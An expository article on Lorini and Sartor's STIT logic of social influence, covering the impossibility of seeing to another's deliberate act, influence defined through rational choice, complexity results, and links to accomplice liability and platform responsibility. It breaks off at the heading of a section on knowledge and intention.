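# Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor's logic of social influence and responsibility

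## STIT logic and the puzzle of making someone else act

Lorini and Sartor's logic of social influence is a formal theory of how one agent gets another, who still acts by choice, to do something. It extends STIT logic, the logic of sentences of the form "agent i sees to it that φ", where φ is any statement. Emiliano Lorini is a logician at IRIT-CNRS, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. Giovanni Sartor is a legal theorist at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute in Florence.

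Lorini and Sartor presented the core of the theory in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (2014) at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Their forty-page article on it, *A STIT logic for reasoning about social influence* (2016), appeared in the journal Studia Logica, which had put it online in October 2015. Lorini's *Publications* (2023) lists three more joint papers on the subject. Two were papers for JURIX, a conference on legal information systems, one on responsibility (2015) and the other on control (2021). The third, on influence through beliefs (2021), also has Grégory Bonnet and Christopher Leturc as co-authors.

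People get one another to act through orders, advice, promises and threats, and also without speaking, for instance by using up something the other person needs. Each case seems to involve two actions, the second of which the first agent somehow produced. But it is hard to see how the first agent could settle what the second does while the second still has a say in it. In STIT logic this combination is provably contradictory, and Lorini and Sartor start from this problem.

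### Moments, histories and choices

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea of a logic of agency to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. STIT logic, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed from the late 1980s, likewise describes an action by its result, without naming the action itself. For example, Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, expresses i's killing of j as "i sees to it that j is dead".

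STIT logic represents possible courses of events as a tree, with one past and many futures. A moment is a point where the future may branch, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Suppose that at moment m1 Ann is leaving a house where Ben will remain, and she either locks the only door or leaves it unlocked. At the next moment Ben does one of two things, depending on Ann's choice.

| History | Ann's choice at m1 | Next moment | What Ben does there | Is it raining then? | Is Ben indoors then? |
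|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | locks the door | m2 | reads | yes | yes |
| h2 | locks the door | m2 | sleeps | yes | yes |
| h3 | leaves it unlocked | m3 | goes out | yes | no |
| h4 | leaves it unlocked | m3 | stays in | yes | yes |

In this logic, a choice is a set of histories. Ann's choices at m1 are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. They form a partition, so every history through the moment falls into exactly one of them. Ann selects {h1, h2} by locking the door, but which of the two histories comes about is not up to her. Ben has only one choice at m1, the set of all four histories, so he has no real choice there. The theory allows for this, and Belnap remarks that most of us may be in this situation most of the time, and certainly are when asleep.

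Two rules govern choices. The puzzle depends on one of them, "no choice between undivided histories", under which an agent cannot choose now between histories that separate only later. Histories h1 and h2 do not separate until m2, so nobody at m1 can choose h1 over h2, not even Ann and Ben together.

The other rule, independence of agents, concerns choices that different agents make at the same moment. If Ben were deciding whether to pick up a book just as Ann decides about the lock, each of the four combinations of their choices would have to occur in some history. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) states the rule as a requirement that every such combination be consistent. Ann therefore cannot take away any option Ben has at that moment, but she can shape his later options, as she does with the lock.

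### Two senses of "seeing to it"

Since the future is open, "Ben will go out" is neither true nor false at m1 taken alone. It is true at m1 on h3 and false at m1 on the other three histories. Every formula therefore gets its truth value at a moment on a history, and four operators are enough to state the puzzle:

- □φ: φ holds on every history through the present moment.
- Xφ: φ holds at the next step of the history.
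- [i stit]φ, the Chellas stit: φ holds on every history in agent i's present choice, so that the choice guarantees φ whatever the others do.
- [i dstit]φ, the deliberative stit: [i stit]φ holds and □φ does not. Agent i's choice guarantees φ, and φ was not already inevitable.

The Chellas stit is too broad to be a notion of action. Suppose Ann locks the door and h1 comes about. It rains at the next step on both histories in her choice, so [Ann stit]X(it rains) is true, although it was going to rain whatever she did. (Course notes on deliberative stit, Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, also use rain to show the problem.) The operator also implies that she sees to it that two and two make four. Brian Chellas, after whom logicians named the operator, had come to dislike this consequence in his own early theory of agency. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992), he calls it "difficult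 to believe" that agents should be responsible for what had to be the case anyway.

Under the deliberative stit, [Ann dstit]X(it rains) is false because the rain was inevitable. [Ann dstit]X(Ben is indoors) is true on h1 because Ben is indoors on both h1 and h2 but not on h3. If Ann leaves the door unlocked and Ben happens to stay in, as on h4, she has not seen to it in either sense that he is indoors, because the same choice was compatible with his going out.

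Despite its name, the deliberative stit involves no reflection or intention. It also does not require that Ann could have guaranteed the opposite. It is enough that leaving the door unlocked makes it possible that Ben will not be indoors. Lorini and Sartor prefer this operator because it captures what they take to be basic to action, that without the action the result might not have come about.

The same test applies to Ben. At m3 on h4 he deliberately sees to it that he is indoors, because he stays when he could have left. At m2 he does not, whether he reads or sleeps, because he can no longer fail to be indoors. So where Ann has guaranteed that Ben is indoors, his being there is not his deliberate act.

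### The contradiction

The example illustrates a general result. Lorini and Sartor prove that if we define influence in the most obvious way, as i's seeing to it that j will act, the resulting formula [i stit]X[j dstit]φ is false at every moment of every model. Their derivation, outlined below, uses one more abbreviation, ◇φ for "φ holds on at least one history through the moment".

1. Assume [i stit]X[j dstit]φ. By the definition of the deliberative stit, this amounts to [i stit]X([j stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ). Agent i guarantees that at the next step j's choice will guarantee φ while φ could still fail.
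2. Whatever i guarantees alone, all the agents guarantee together by their joint choice.
3. Even the joint choice of all agents cannot separate histories that are still undivided at the next moment. Whatever it guarantees about that moment must therefore hold on every history through it, which gives X□([j stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
4. If j's choice guarantees φ, then φ is true. So X□(φ ∧ ◇¬φ), and from this follows X(□φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
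5. At the next moment, then, φ holds on every history and fails on at least one. Every history has a next moment, so the assumption is contradictory.

Agent i's choice would make φ true throughout the next moment, but j's deliberate act requires φ to be false somewhere in that moment. Replacing [i stit] with [i dstit] does not remove the conflict, because [i dstit] implies [i stit].

This proof does not use the independence of agents. Independence is needed in the simpler case where both agents act at once, [i dstit][j dstit]φ. There, every choice j has is compatible with what i is doing, so if i's choice guaranteed that j guarantees φ, each of j's choices would have to guarantee φ, and φ would be inevitable. Independence is the more disputable of the two rules. Sergot (2021) describes it in lecture slides as a technical requirement that one can easily avoid, and quotes Belnap and Perloff's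 rationale for it, which is that one agent's choices can depend on another's only if the other's lie in their causal past. Dropping independence removes the contradiction in the simultaneous case but not in the case with X, which is the one that matters for influence because the influencing act comes first.

### Accepting the impossibility

Before 2014 a logician could take either of two views of this puzzle. Belnap and Perloff held that the impossibility is genuine and that everyday speech is loose. They had their own proof for a backward-looking operator, on which an agent sees to it that φ when some earlier choice by that agent guaranteed that φ holds now. Suppose Ann has, in this sense, seen to it that Ben saw to something. If Ben made his decisive choice after Ann made hers, then some branch from the moment of his choice lacks the result. That branch also lies within Ann's choice, so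 she did not guarantee his act. If he chose before Ann, the matter was already settled when she chose. If they chose at the same moment, independence leaves all of Ben's options open whatever Ann does.

Chellas had objected that it would be "bizarre to deny" that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff grant this for ordinary language, but ask what such sentences really describe, using cases from *The Three Musketeers*. When Queen Anne tells d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he is obliged to see to it that he retrieves them. Cardinal Richelieu forces a choice by seeing to it that Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell. He can consistently guarantee this disjunction without guaranteeing either half. An agent can also see to it that another does not do something. By kidnapping Madame Bonacieux, the Count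 de Wardes sees to it that she does not see to it that she keeps her rendezvous, much as Ann, by locking the door, sees to it that Ben does not go out.

These are good descriptions of what the first agent does, and they show that the impossibility is less serious than it looks. But they don't cover what the second agent then does. D'Artagnan may disobey, and Bonacieux may prefer the cell. If Bonacieux agrees to spy because the cell is worse, the forced-choice formula shows that he had two options, but not why the Cardinal could count on him to choose spying.

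### The logics of "bringing it about"

In the other tradition, the everyday sentence is not a contradiction. The philosopher Ingmar Pörn developed a logic of "bringing it about" in the 1970s, with an operator E in place of stit. As Belnap reports the 1977 version, agent a brings it about that p when p is necessary for something that a does and p is not independent of a's action. The first condition is met if p holds in every hypothetical situation in which a does at least as much as in the actual one. The second is met if p fails in at least one situation in which the opposite of everything a does is the case.

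Pörn also requires that things might have gone otherwise, but his definition doesn't test both agents against a common set of open histories. To see the effect, consider two situations, the actual one, where φ is true, and another where φ is false. Suppose the actual situation is the only one in which i does at least as much as i actually does, and likewise for j. Suppose also that the other situation is the one to consider if either agent had done the opposite. Then j brings about φ, since φ holds in the first situation and fails in the second. Likewise, i brings it about that j brings about φ, since j does so in the first situation and not in the second. EᵢEⱼφ is therefore true without contradiction, because the situation in which φ fails, though required for j's agency, does not have to be among those that i's action leaves open.

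Lorini and Sartor note that the formula is also consistent in the logic Dag Elgesem proposed in 1997. They add that Santos, Jones and Carmo extended Elgesem's operator the same year to deal with results that one agent produces by influencing others.

Commands, delegation and hired help are common, and a logic in which nobody ever makes anybody do anything seems poorly suited to describing them. Chellas's early theory contained the principle that if a sees to it that b sees to something, then a sees to it too. Chellas links this principle to the legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "who acts through another acts himself". In STIT logic the corresponding principle for deliberate acts is true only because its condition never holds, so it doesn't capture what lawyers mean by the maxim. Pörn's approach, however, has weak foundations. Belnap considers the 1977 version the best of its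 kind, but still finds it unclear what it would be for a situation to be one in which the opposite of everything an agent does is the case.

### What must have been avoidable

The two traditions disagree about whether an act must have been avoidable, at the moment of acting, to count as the agent's own. Ben, behind the locked door, may be happy with his book and have no wish to leave. Anyone who says that he stays in of his own accord is assuming that an unavoidable act can still be one's own. On the STIT view, staying in is not his doing; at most, reading rather than sleeping is. Lorini and Sartor take the STIT side. They hold that we can properly attribute an outcome to an action only if the outcome might not have obtained without the action, and that the contradiction correctly reflects this. They add that Elgesem understands the condition differently, so their argument is unlikely to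 persuade someone who starts from Elgesem's reading.

Their other complaint is that neither Pörn's operator nor Elgesem's can represent time. In social influence, the influencer acts first, the influencee's situation changes, and the influencee then acts in the changed situation. The two-situation model above does not mark i's action as the earlier one, and it cannot express what j could still have done once i had acted.

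Adding tense operators to a logic of bringing it about could close the gap, but it would also sharpen the disagreement. If φ can still fail after i has acted, i has not guaranteed j's act. If φ can no longer fail, j's act was unavoidable by the time it happened, and a defender of EᵢEⱼφ has to explain why the act is still j's. Lorini and Sartor accept that φ can still fail, and weaken the guarantee so that i ensures only that j will act if j chooses rationally.

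## Lorini and Sartor's answer: influence through another agent's rational choice

A guarantee of this weaker kind is useful only if an act can be someone's own and still have a cause outside them. Lorini and Sartor take this premise from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1912 that people act freely if they could have done otherwise, meaning only that they would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. This condition allows the actual choice to come from the person's preferences or from a situation that somebody else arranged. Lorini and Sartor also cite Leibniz, who counted rules backed by punishment and reward among the "causes which make an action exist".

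A threat can therefore cause a voluntary act if it works through the will of the person threatened. Lorini and Sartor's informal account of influence follows from this. One agent influences another by changing the other's options, or the gains and losses attached to them, so that the other prefers something different.

The logic is stricter than Moore's view, on which an act can be free even if it was always going to happen. In STIT logic, a deliberate act must still be avoidable when the agent acts.

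### The definition

To make the influencer's guarantee conditional on the influencee's rationality, Lorini and Sartor add to each STIT model a record of which choices are rational for which agent. The formula rat j is true on a history if the choice j makes there is one of j's rational choices, meaning one that j prefers among those available. Every agent has at least one rational choice at every moment, and may have several if some options tie. Two definitions then give influence:

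- [j rdstit]φ stands for rat j → [j dstit]φ. If j's present choice is rational, j deliberately sees to it that φ.
- [i infl j]φ stands for [i stit]X[j rdstit]φ. Agent i's choice guarantees that, at the next step, if j chooses rationally then j deliberately sees to it that φ.

This definition avoids the earlier contradiction because φ only has to hold on the histories where j chooses rationally, and can fail on the others.

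φ must fail on at least one of j's choices that are not rational. Agent j always has some rational choice, and on that choice j's act is deliberate, which requires some history where φ is false. That history must belong to a choice that is not rational. So i can influence j only where j can also act against j's own preferences.

The definition also explains why Cardinal Richelieu could count on Bonacieux to spy. If Bonacieux prefers spying to the cell, spying is his only rational choice. The Cardinal's threat then guarantees that he will agree to spy if he chooses rationally, although he could still go back to his cell.

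### Removing an option, adding a reward

In Lorini and Sartor's example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent 1 eats one of them, and then agent 2 eats one of the remaining two. Agent 2 likes apples best and pears least.

| Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 can then eat | Agent 2's rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| the apple | the banana or the pear | the banana |
| the banana | the apple or the pear | the apple |
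| the pear | the apple or the banana | the apple |

Suppose agent 1 eats the apple. Two histories run through the next moment. On one, agent 2 eats the banana, which is a rational choice, so the definition requires that she deliberately sees to it that she eats the banana. She does, because her choice guarantees it and she could have eaten the pear. On the other history she eats the pear, which is not a rational choice, so the conditional "if she chooses rationally, she deliberately sees to it that she eats the banana" is true there as well. The conditional holds on both histories that agent 1's choice leaves open, so agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to eat the banana.

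The example works only if agent 2 strictly prefers one fruit to the other. If she liked bananas and pears equally, both choices would be rational, and agent 1 would not have influenced her to eat either one.

Agent 1 exerts influence here by removing an option, but a reward can have the same effect while leaving every option available. Suppose a purchasing bot is programmed to place whichever order earns it the most. An ordinary order earns it 10 euros and an order for an illegal drug earns it 5, so the ordinary order is its rational choice. A customer then promises another 20 euros for the drug order. The bot can still place either order, but only the drug order is now rational, so the customer has influenced the bot to buy the drug.

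The purchase is rational but illegal, and the logic must allow that combination to cover bribes and threats. Lorini and Sartor contrast their rational choices with a formally similar device in John Horty's logic of obligation. Horty's utilitarian version assigns each history one value for the whole community and uses these values to determine what each person ought to do. Lorini and Sartor need a separate preference ordering for each agent because they want to describe how an influencee would act, not how anyone should act. Their definition can be combined with a logic of obligation to distinguish permissible from impermissible influence.

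### What follows from the definition

It follows directly that if i influences j to bring about φ, then φ is still avoidable after i has acted. Nobody can influence anybody to make a tautology true, since no choice could make it false, or to make a contradiction true, since no choice could do so.

If i influences j to bring about φ and influences j to bring about ψ, then i influences j to bring about both. The converse does not hold. By eating the apple, agent 1 influences agent 2 to bring about that the apple is gone and she eats the banana, which she could have made false by eating the pear. But agent 1 does not influence her to bring about that the apple is gone, because by the time she acts she cannot change that.

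One agent cannot influence two others to produce conflicting results at the same step. Suppose i influenced j to get a door open and k to get it shut. Both j and k would have a rational choice, and by the independence of agents some history would combine these choices, so the door would be both open and shut on that history. Unlike the original contradiction, this argument needs independence, so a logician who gives up independence also gives up this property. One agent can still influence two others to make conflicting efforts, as when an auctioneer influences two people to bid for the same painting.

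Influence can also run in chains. Lorini and Sartor prove that i influences j to influence k to bring about φ exactly when i influences j to ensure that, one step later, k will deliberately see to it that φ if k chooses rationally. Such a chain differs from i influencing k directly, because j might act irrationally and would then not influence k. Agent i therefore guarantees φ only on the condition that both j and k choose rationally.

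These results are theorems of a logic that Lorini and Sartor call DR-STIT, for which they give a complete axiomatisation, that is, a list of axioms and rules from which every valid formula follows. Few of these are specific to rational choice, mainly the principles that every agent always has a rational choice and that whether j's choice is rational depends only on which choice j makes.

### Does influence have to make a difference?

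In the last two rows of the fruit table, agent 2 gets the apple, which she already wanted. The definition still counts agent 1 as having influenced her to eat it, so it is broader than the informal account, on which the influenced agent comes to prefer something different. Lorini and Sartor describe their operator as a minimal condition under which i's choice is sufficient for j's act. In the same paper, they define a narrower notion for cases where i's choice also made a difference.

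What Lorini and Sartor call strong influence requires both [i infl j]φ and ¬□X[j rstit]φ, where [j rstit]φ stands for rat j → [j stit]φ. The second condition means that on at least one history, perhaps one where i chooses differently, j chooses rationally at the next step without guaranteeing φ.

Their 2021 JURIX paper on control does something similar by replacing the outer operator, which gives [i dstit]X[j rdstit]φ. Here too, i must have been able to do something that would not have had the effect, but the effect is j's *deliberate* act. Strong influence implies the 2021 version, which implies the basic 2014 definition. Three cases distinguish these definitions.

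| Case | 2014 influence | 2021 version | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 eats the apple, so agent 2 prefers the banana | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 1 can reach only the banana and the pear, and eats the pear; agent 2 prefers the apple | yes | no | no |
| Ann could have locked Ben in but leaves the door unlocked; Ben prefers to stay in | yes | yes | no |

In the second case, if agent 2 is rational, she will deliberately eat the apple whatever agent 1 does. Both narrower notions exclude this case.

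They give different results for Ann and Ben. With the door unlocked, Ben's only rational choice is to stay in, and he does so deliberately because he could leave. If Ann had locked the door, he would still have been indoors, but not deliberately. Her choice therefore affects whether he deliberately stays in, which is enough for the 2021 version. Strong influence requires her choice to change what Ben's rational choice guarantees, and it doesn't, because he would be indoors whichever choice she made.

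Strong influence gives the more natural answer here, because it would be odd to say that Ann got Ben to stay in by leaving the door unlocked. The 2021 version does capture the fact that she left the matter to him. But strong influence gives an odd result in the original fruit example. Agent 1 strongly influences agent 2 to eat the apple merely by eating the pear, because agent 1 could have eaten the apple instead. The added clause compares i's choice with any alternative, however far-fetched, whereas the informal account compares it with what j would have preferred if i had left things alone. None of the three formulas specifies which choice counts as leaving things alone.

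It is unclear which version Lorini and Sartor's longer 2016 article adopted. The 2021 JURIX paper reports its definition with [i dstit] in front, while Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* (2022), report it with [i stit]. The abstract of the 2016 article mentions only "special operators". In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021), Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues use another variant, with [i dstit] outside and [j rstit] inside, so that j's act no longer has to be avoidable.

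### Where rationality comes from

The ranking of the three fruits appears nowhere in the formal model, which contains only a label marking the banana choice as rational once the apple has gone. Moving the label to the pear would break no axiom, and agent 1 would then influence agent 2 to eat the fruit she likes least. Lorini and Sartor concede in their conclusion that DR-STIT does not cover how rational choices relate to preferences over outcomes. In the purchasing bot case, therefore, nobody could derive from the logic alone that 20 euros was enough to change the order. The modeller has to work this out before placing the labels.

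Treating rationality as a bare label has the advantage of keeping the definition neutral between theories of rational choice. Later authors have defined rationality in different ways. Bonnet and colleagues derive it from an agent's beliefs and a ranking of histories as good, neutral or bad, while Herzig and colleagues derive it from outcomes.

In the models of Herzig and colleagues, a state specifies which facts hold, which agents have the power to change each fact, and which are attempting to. A fact changes at the next step exactly when an agent with power over it attempts to change it. A formula for each agent replaces the label and describes the next states that are best for that agent.

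Their example has two agents in a room where the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 controls the heating and agent 2 controls the window. Agent 2 wants to save energy, so it wants the window closed whenever the heating is on. With h for "the heating is on" and w for "the window is closed", agent 2 is rational when X(h → w) is true. While the heating stays off, the formula is true whether the window is open or closed. Then agent 1 switches the heating on. If agent 2 now leaves the window open, h will be true and w false at the next step, so agent 2's only rational choice is to close it. Agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to close the window, and this time the conclusion follows from what agent 2 wants.

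The calculation must also cover the case where agent 2 closes the window at the same moment as agent 1 turns on the heating. Agent 2's rational choice at the next step is then to leave it closed. This still counts as deliberately seeing to it that the window will be closed, because agent 2 could have opened it again.

This answers the objection for preferences that a formula can express, but it needs a safeguard that is built into DR-STIT. Suppose agent 2 had no power over the window. Once the heating was on, nothing agent 2 did would make X(h → w) true, so agent 2 would have no rational choice. Every statement beginning "if agent 2 chooses rationally" would then be vacuously true, and agent 1 would count as influencing agent 2 to bring about anything, even a tautology. DR-STIT excludes this with the axiom that everyone always has a rational choice. In the newer setting, the modeller has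 to pick a formula that the agent can always satisfy, such as one that is true when the agent achieves the best outcome within reach.

The main purpose of the 2022 paper was to make such reasoning feasible for a computer. Ordinary STIT logic is hard to automate. Herzig and colleagues collect the known results on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in any model at all:

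- With two or more agents and no operators for time, it is NEXPTIME-complete. The best known methods take time that is exponential in the length of the formula, even with the help of lucky guesses.
- With operators for "next" and "until", it is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means doubly exponential time.
- With operators for groups of agents, it is undecidable. No program can answer correctly in every case.

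DR-STIT's only group operator is for the group of all agents, and Lorini and Sartor left the logic's decidability open. Model checking, which determines whether a formula is true in a given model, is usually easier than deciding satisfiability. It is hardly practicable for ordinary STIT logic, however, because the models are typically infinite. Herzig and colleagues use models with compact finite descriptions and prove that model checking for them is PSPACE-complete. The memory required therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may still be exponential. A program can thus check whether one agent influences another in a particular finite scenario, but the result does not make the older satisfiability problems any easier.

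### Guarantees and probabilities

Another objection is that the definition is too strict, because agent i's choice must ensure that *every* rational choice of j brings about φ. Most advertising, advice and social pressure only make an act more likely. Suppose a discount raises the share of customers who buy a product from 2% to 3%. The shop has influenced its customers in the ordinary sense, but it has not ensured that any given customer will buy if rational.

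The influence also disappears if a third person could take the banana at the moment agent 1 takes the apple, because agent 1's choice then no longer ensures that agent 2 will eat the banana. This is true even on the histories where the third person leaves the banana alone, since [i stit] requires the result to hold whatever the other agents do.

The guarantee holds only if j is rational, so a claim of influence can still be true when the influencee acts against their own preferences. This condition does not resolve the discount example, however, because the customers who don't buy may be rational.

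A better reply is that the percentages describe a population, but the definition applies to individuals. Perhaps the discount made buying the only rational choice for one customer in a hundred and changed nothing for the rest. The shop's influence on that one customer then meets the definition, and the figure of one in a hundred reflects ignorance about which customer it was. This reply works if each customer's preferences determine how that customer responds, but it fails if a single customer's response is itself a matter of chance. The logic would then need probabilities on histories, and a threshold or a comparison of probabilities in place of "every rational choice". DR-STIT has neither, so it describes only influence that ensures a rational influencee performs the act.

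## When the influencer answers for what the other agent does

The customer who pays a bot to order an illegal drug has influenced it to break the law. The formula for this influence doesn't settle whether the customer answers for the order, because it also describes someone who pays a bot to order medicine. In criminal law, the person who commits the crime is the principal, and anyone who induces, helps or encourages the principal is an accomplice, or secondary party. Under England's Accessories and Abettors Act of 1861, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence can be tried and punished "as a principal offender".

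Kutz points out in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that this arrangement is lopsided. A principal must do something that fits the definition of a particular crime, such as burning or robbing, but almost any act can make someone an accomplice, including lending tools or offering a few encouraging words. The accomplice is then guilty of the principal's crime rather than a lesser crime of helping. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abandoning the category altogether.

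### Why the principal must stay free

Accomplice liability makes sense only if the principal, who commits the crime, remains a responsible agent. Gardner (2006), in *Complicity and causality*, illustrates this with a hired killer. Someone who pays a hitman causes the killing, and through it the death, but has not killed anyone. Calling the client the killer would ignore the fact that the hitman did the killing. Gardner defines killing, roughly, as causing death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. By this definition, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food has killed the child, while a parent who fails to stop a poisoner is at most complicit in what the poisoner does. Gardner calls acts like killing and torturing "nonproxyable", a word he takes from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, because nobody can perform them through another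 person.

STIT logic makes nearly the same distinction. If the payment makes killing the hitman's only rational choice, the client has influenced him to kill, and he kills deliberately because he could have refused. If the client had instead rigged the gun to fire whatever the hitman did, the death would not be the hitman's deliberate act, and the client alone would have seen to it that the victim died.

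The reasons differ, though. In the logic, the hitman's act is his own because he had an alternative. Gardner thinks the hitman's ability to change his mind doesn't matter and is causally no different from a change in the wind after someone has thrown a ball. For Gardner, the hitman is the principal because the death comes about through his killing. According to Kutz, Kadish held that the law presumes principals have free will, so causation cannot link an accomplice to the crime and complicity has to provide the link. Lorini and Sartor are closer to Gardner than to Kadish, because they take from Moore and Leibniz the premise that another person's action can be a cause of a free act.

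The logic requires only a little freedom. Bonacieux has enough because he can go back to his cell, and he would still have enough if the alternative were death. Criminal law often excuses people who act under a sufficiently grave threat, but the definition of influence does not distinguish such a threat from an ordinary bribe. Using the definition in law would require a separate account of excuses.

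In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) formalise influence and then influence-based responsibility. An agent has this kind of responsibility when it causes another agent to break a rule, which they call a primary violation. In their view, the notion captures the core of accomplice responsibility in legal systems and could be useful in governing multi-agent systems. A customer whose offer causes a bot to place an illegal order is responsible in this sense. Someone who pays for medicine is not, and neither is a customer whose offer the bot ignores, because neither case involves a primary violation.

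### Responsibility for not using influence

People may also have to answer for wrongs that they could have prevented. The 2021 JURIX paper on control covers this case, for which Lorini and Sartor need influence on inaction as well as on action. Agent i influences j not to do something by bringing it about that j, if rational, will refrain. One can write this as [i dstit]X(rat j → ¬[j dstit]φ), following the pattern of the paper's definition of influence on action.

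The negation in this formula matters because agent i can guarantee j's inaction, as Ann does by locking the door, but cannot guarantee j's deliberate act. Force can therefore count as influencing someone not to act, but never as influencing someone to act. For example, a platform influences a publisher not to post both by deleting the publisher's account and by threatening a large enough fine, although only the threatened publisher still has a choice.

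Values determine which acts the influencer should bring about or prevent. Under a given condition, a positive value calls for an act and a negative value forbids one. For example, if a story is fake, its publisher should tag it as fake, and if a message contains hate speech, nobody should post it. Agent i has control over j with respect to certain values if i can influence j to do what those values call for and refrain from what they forbid. Control is an ability, so i can have it without using it.

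The paper defines two kinds of responsibility in these terms. An agent is responsible for failing to exercise control if the values applied and the agent had control but did not use it. Normative responsibility is narrower because it excludes failures that were needed to secure something more important.

In the paper's example, an online platform has to weigh getting fake news tagged against stopping hate speech and malware. Suppose it deals with a single publisher, who is indifferent to tags but profits from hate speech and malware. The platform can reward tagging or police the other two, but lacks the resources to do both. The weights are made up for illustration: 3 for getting a fake story tagged, 5 for stopping hate speech and 4 for stopping malware.

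| Platform's choice | Publisher's rational choices about the tag | Hate speech and malware | Weight secured by influence | Fails to exercise control over tagging? | Normatively responsible for that failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewards tags | tag | continue | 3 | no | no |
| polices hate speech and malware | tag or don't tag | stop | 9 | yes | no |
| does nothing | tag or don't tag | continue | 0 | yes | yes |

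In the second row, the platform has an excuse, because rewarding tags would have secured 3 but lost 9. The excuse would fail if tagging had a weight of 12. It would also fail if the platform could take both measures, because it would then have had no need to neglect tagging. A platform that rewards tags has no failure on tagging to answer for, but it is normatively responsible for letting hate speech and malware continue.

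In the last row, the formula for failing to exercise control conflicts with the paper's prose. The publisher is indifferent, so tagging and not tagging are both rational, and it may happen to tag the story. Even then, the story was fake, and the platform could have influenced the publisher to tag it but did not. This is enough to satisfy the formula, so the platform is responsible even though the publisher did what the value required. In the paper's prose, this responsibility presupposes that the influencee misbehaves.

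The formula does not describe responsibility for what another agent does, though one could defend it as a description of negligence that happened to do no harm, like leaving a machine unguarded on a day when nobody goes near it. It also differs from the 2015 notion, which depends on a violation. Other formal accounts include the outcome. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025), responsibility arises only once a prohibited outcome has occurred. An agent who broke the law then bears legal responsibility. If nobody broke it, an agent who could have prevented the outcome by a safe action bears "counterfactual responsibility". *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) similarly makes an agent passively responsible for an outcome if the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same.

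The simplest repair is to add the condition that the publisher does not tag the story. The platform is then responsible only on the history where the story goes out untagged, even though it makes the same choice on the history where the publisher tags it. Anyone who thinks this makes responsibility depend too much on luck could keep both formulas, the original for the platform's lapse and the amended one for its part in the publisher's wrong.

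### Does an accomplice have to make a difference?

Gardner and Kutz disagree about whether an accomplice must make a causal difference to the principal's wrong. Gardner holds that there is no other way to take part in it. In his view, both principals and accomplices make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through principals. Kutz replies that people can be accomplices to crimes they did nothing to cause.

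Inducing a crime fits Gardner's view easily, because the principal would not otherwise have committed it. Helping is harder to fit when, for example, someone lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner argues that the lender still made a difference, and compares her to an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have sold the weapons anyway. The dealer's sales replaced a competitor's, but he must still justify his own. He could use the competitor's sales to justify them only if he had sold arms in order to prevent those sales. Similarly, the lender replaced a burglary she had no part in with one to which she contributed.

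Kutz objects that this is a difference but not a causal one. If someone hands a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, a murder in red replaces a murder in green, but the shirt has no causal bearing on the killing. He also uses two court cases:

- In a New Zealand case from 1987, a man named Larkin overheard a plan to rob a liquor store and, without telling the burglars, went to keep watch outside. The court found that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice to the burglary. Kutz argues that if he had come in time he would have been one, even if he never gave a warning and made no difference to the crime.
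- In an Alabama case from 1894, a judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man, and telegraphed an operator not to deliver a warning to the victim. The court held that it was enough to have deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that he would have taken it.

Kutz concludes that an accomplice's act must be of a kind that could have contributed to the crime, whether or not it did.

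The basic 2014 definition of influence does not require the influencer to make a difference to what the other agent does, and it is broader than even Kutz would want. Suppose a burglar is so determined that breaking in will be his only rational choice whatever anyone else does now. Every choice open to a passer-by guarantees that the burglar will break in if he is rational, so by this definition a passer-by who merely says hello has influenced him to do it. But Kutz gives a greeting as an example of an act that cannot make anyone an accomplice.

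The 2021 version and strong influence exclude the passer-by, but they also exclude the lender, because the burglar was going to break in anyway. They do not cover Larkin or Tally either, whose help did not work through the principals' preferences. Tally made the killing more likely to succeed without giving the killers any new reason to attempt it.

These definitions therefore suit people who induce crimes better than people who help with them. English law makes a similar distinction, according to Dyson's *The Contribution of Complicity* (2022). Someone who procures an offence must be a but-for cause of it, meaning it would not have happened without them. Someone who assists or encourages an offence must contribute significantly but need not be a but-for cause.

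Even for procuring, the match is imperfect. Suppose a clerk will falsify a record for a total of at least 100 euros, but not for less. Two people each offer 100 euros at the same time. Each offer is enough whatever the other person does, so each person has influenced the clerk under both narrower definitions, although neither offer was a but-for cause. If each person instead has only 50 euros and offers it, each offer is a but-for cause, but neither is enough alone, so neither person has influenced the clerk.

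A test based on prevention gives the opposite results. With offers of 100 euros, neither person alone could have ensured that a rational clerk would refuse, but with offers of 50 euros, either one could have. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) examines the "responsibility gap" that such a test can leave, in which a group causes harm but no individual is responsible. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and neither alone can prevent the harm.

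The offers of 50 euros are more like a case in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, where a car is so heavy that it takes two men to push it. No single man guarantees that the car moves, but each seems at least somewhat responsible. The paper introduces "contributive responsibility" to cover this. Lorini and Sartor's logic would need a similar concept to describe people who can bribe a clerk only by pooling their money.

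### Knowledge and intention

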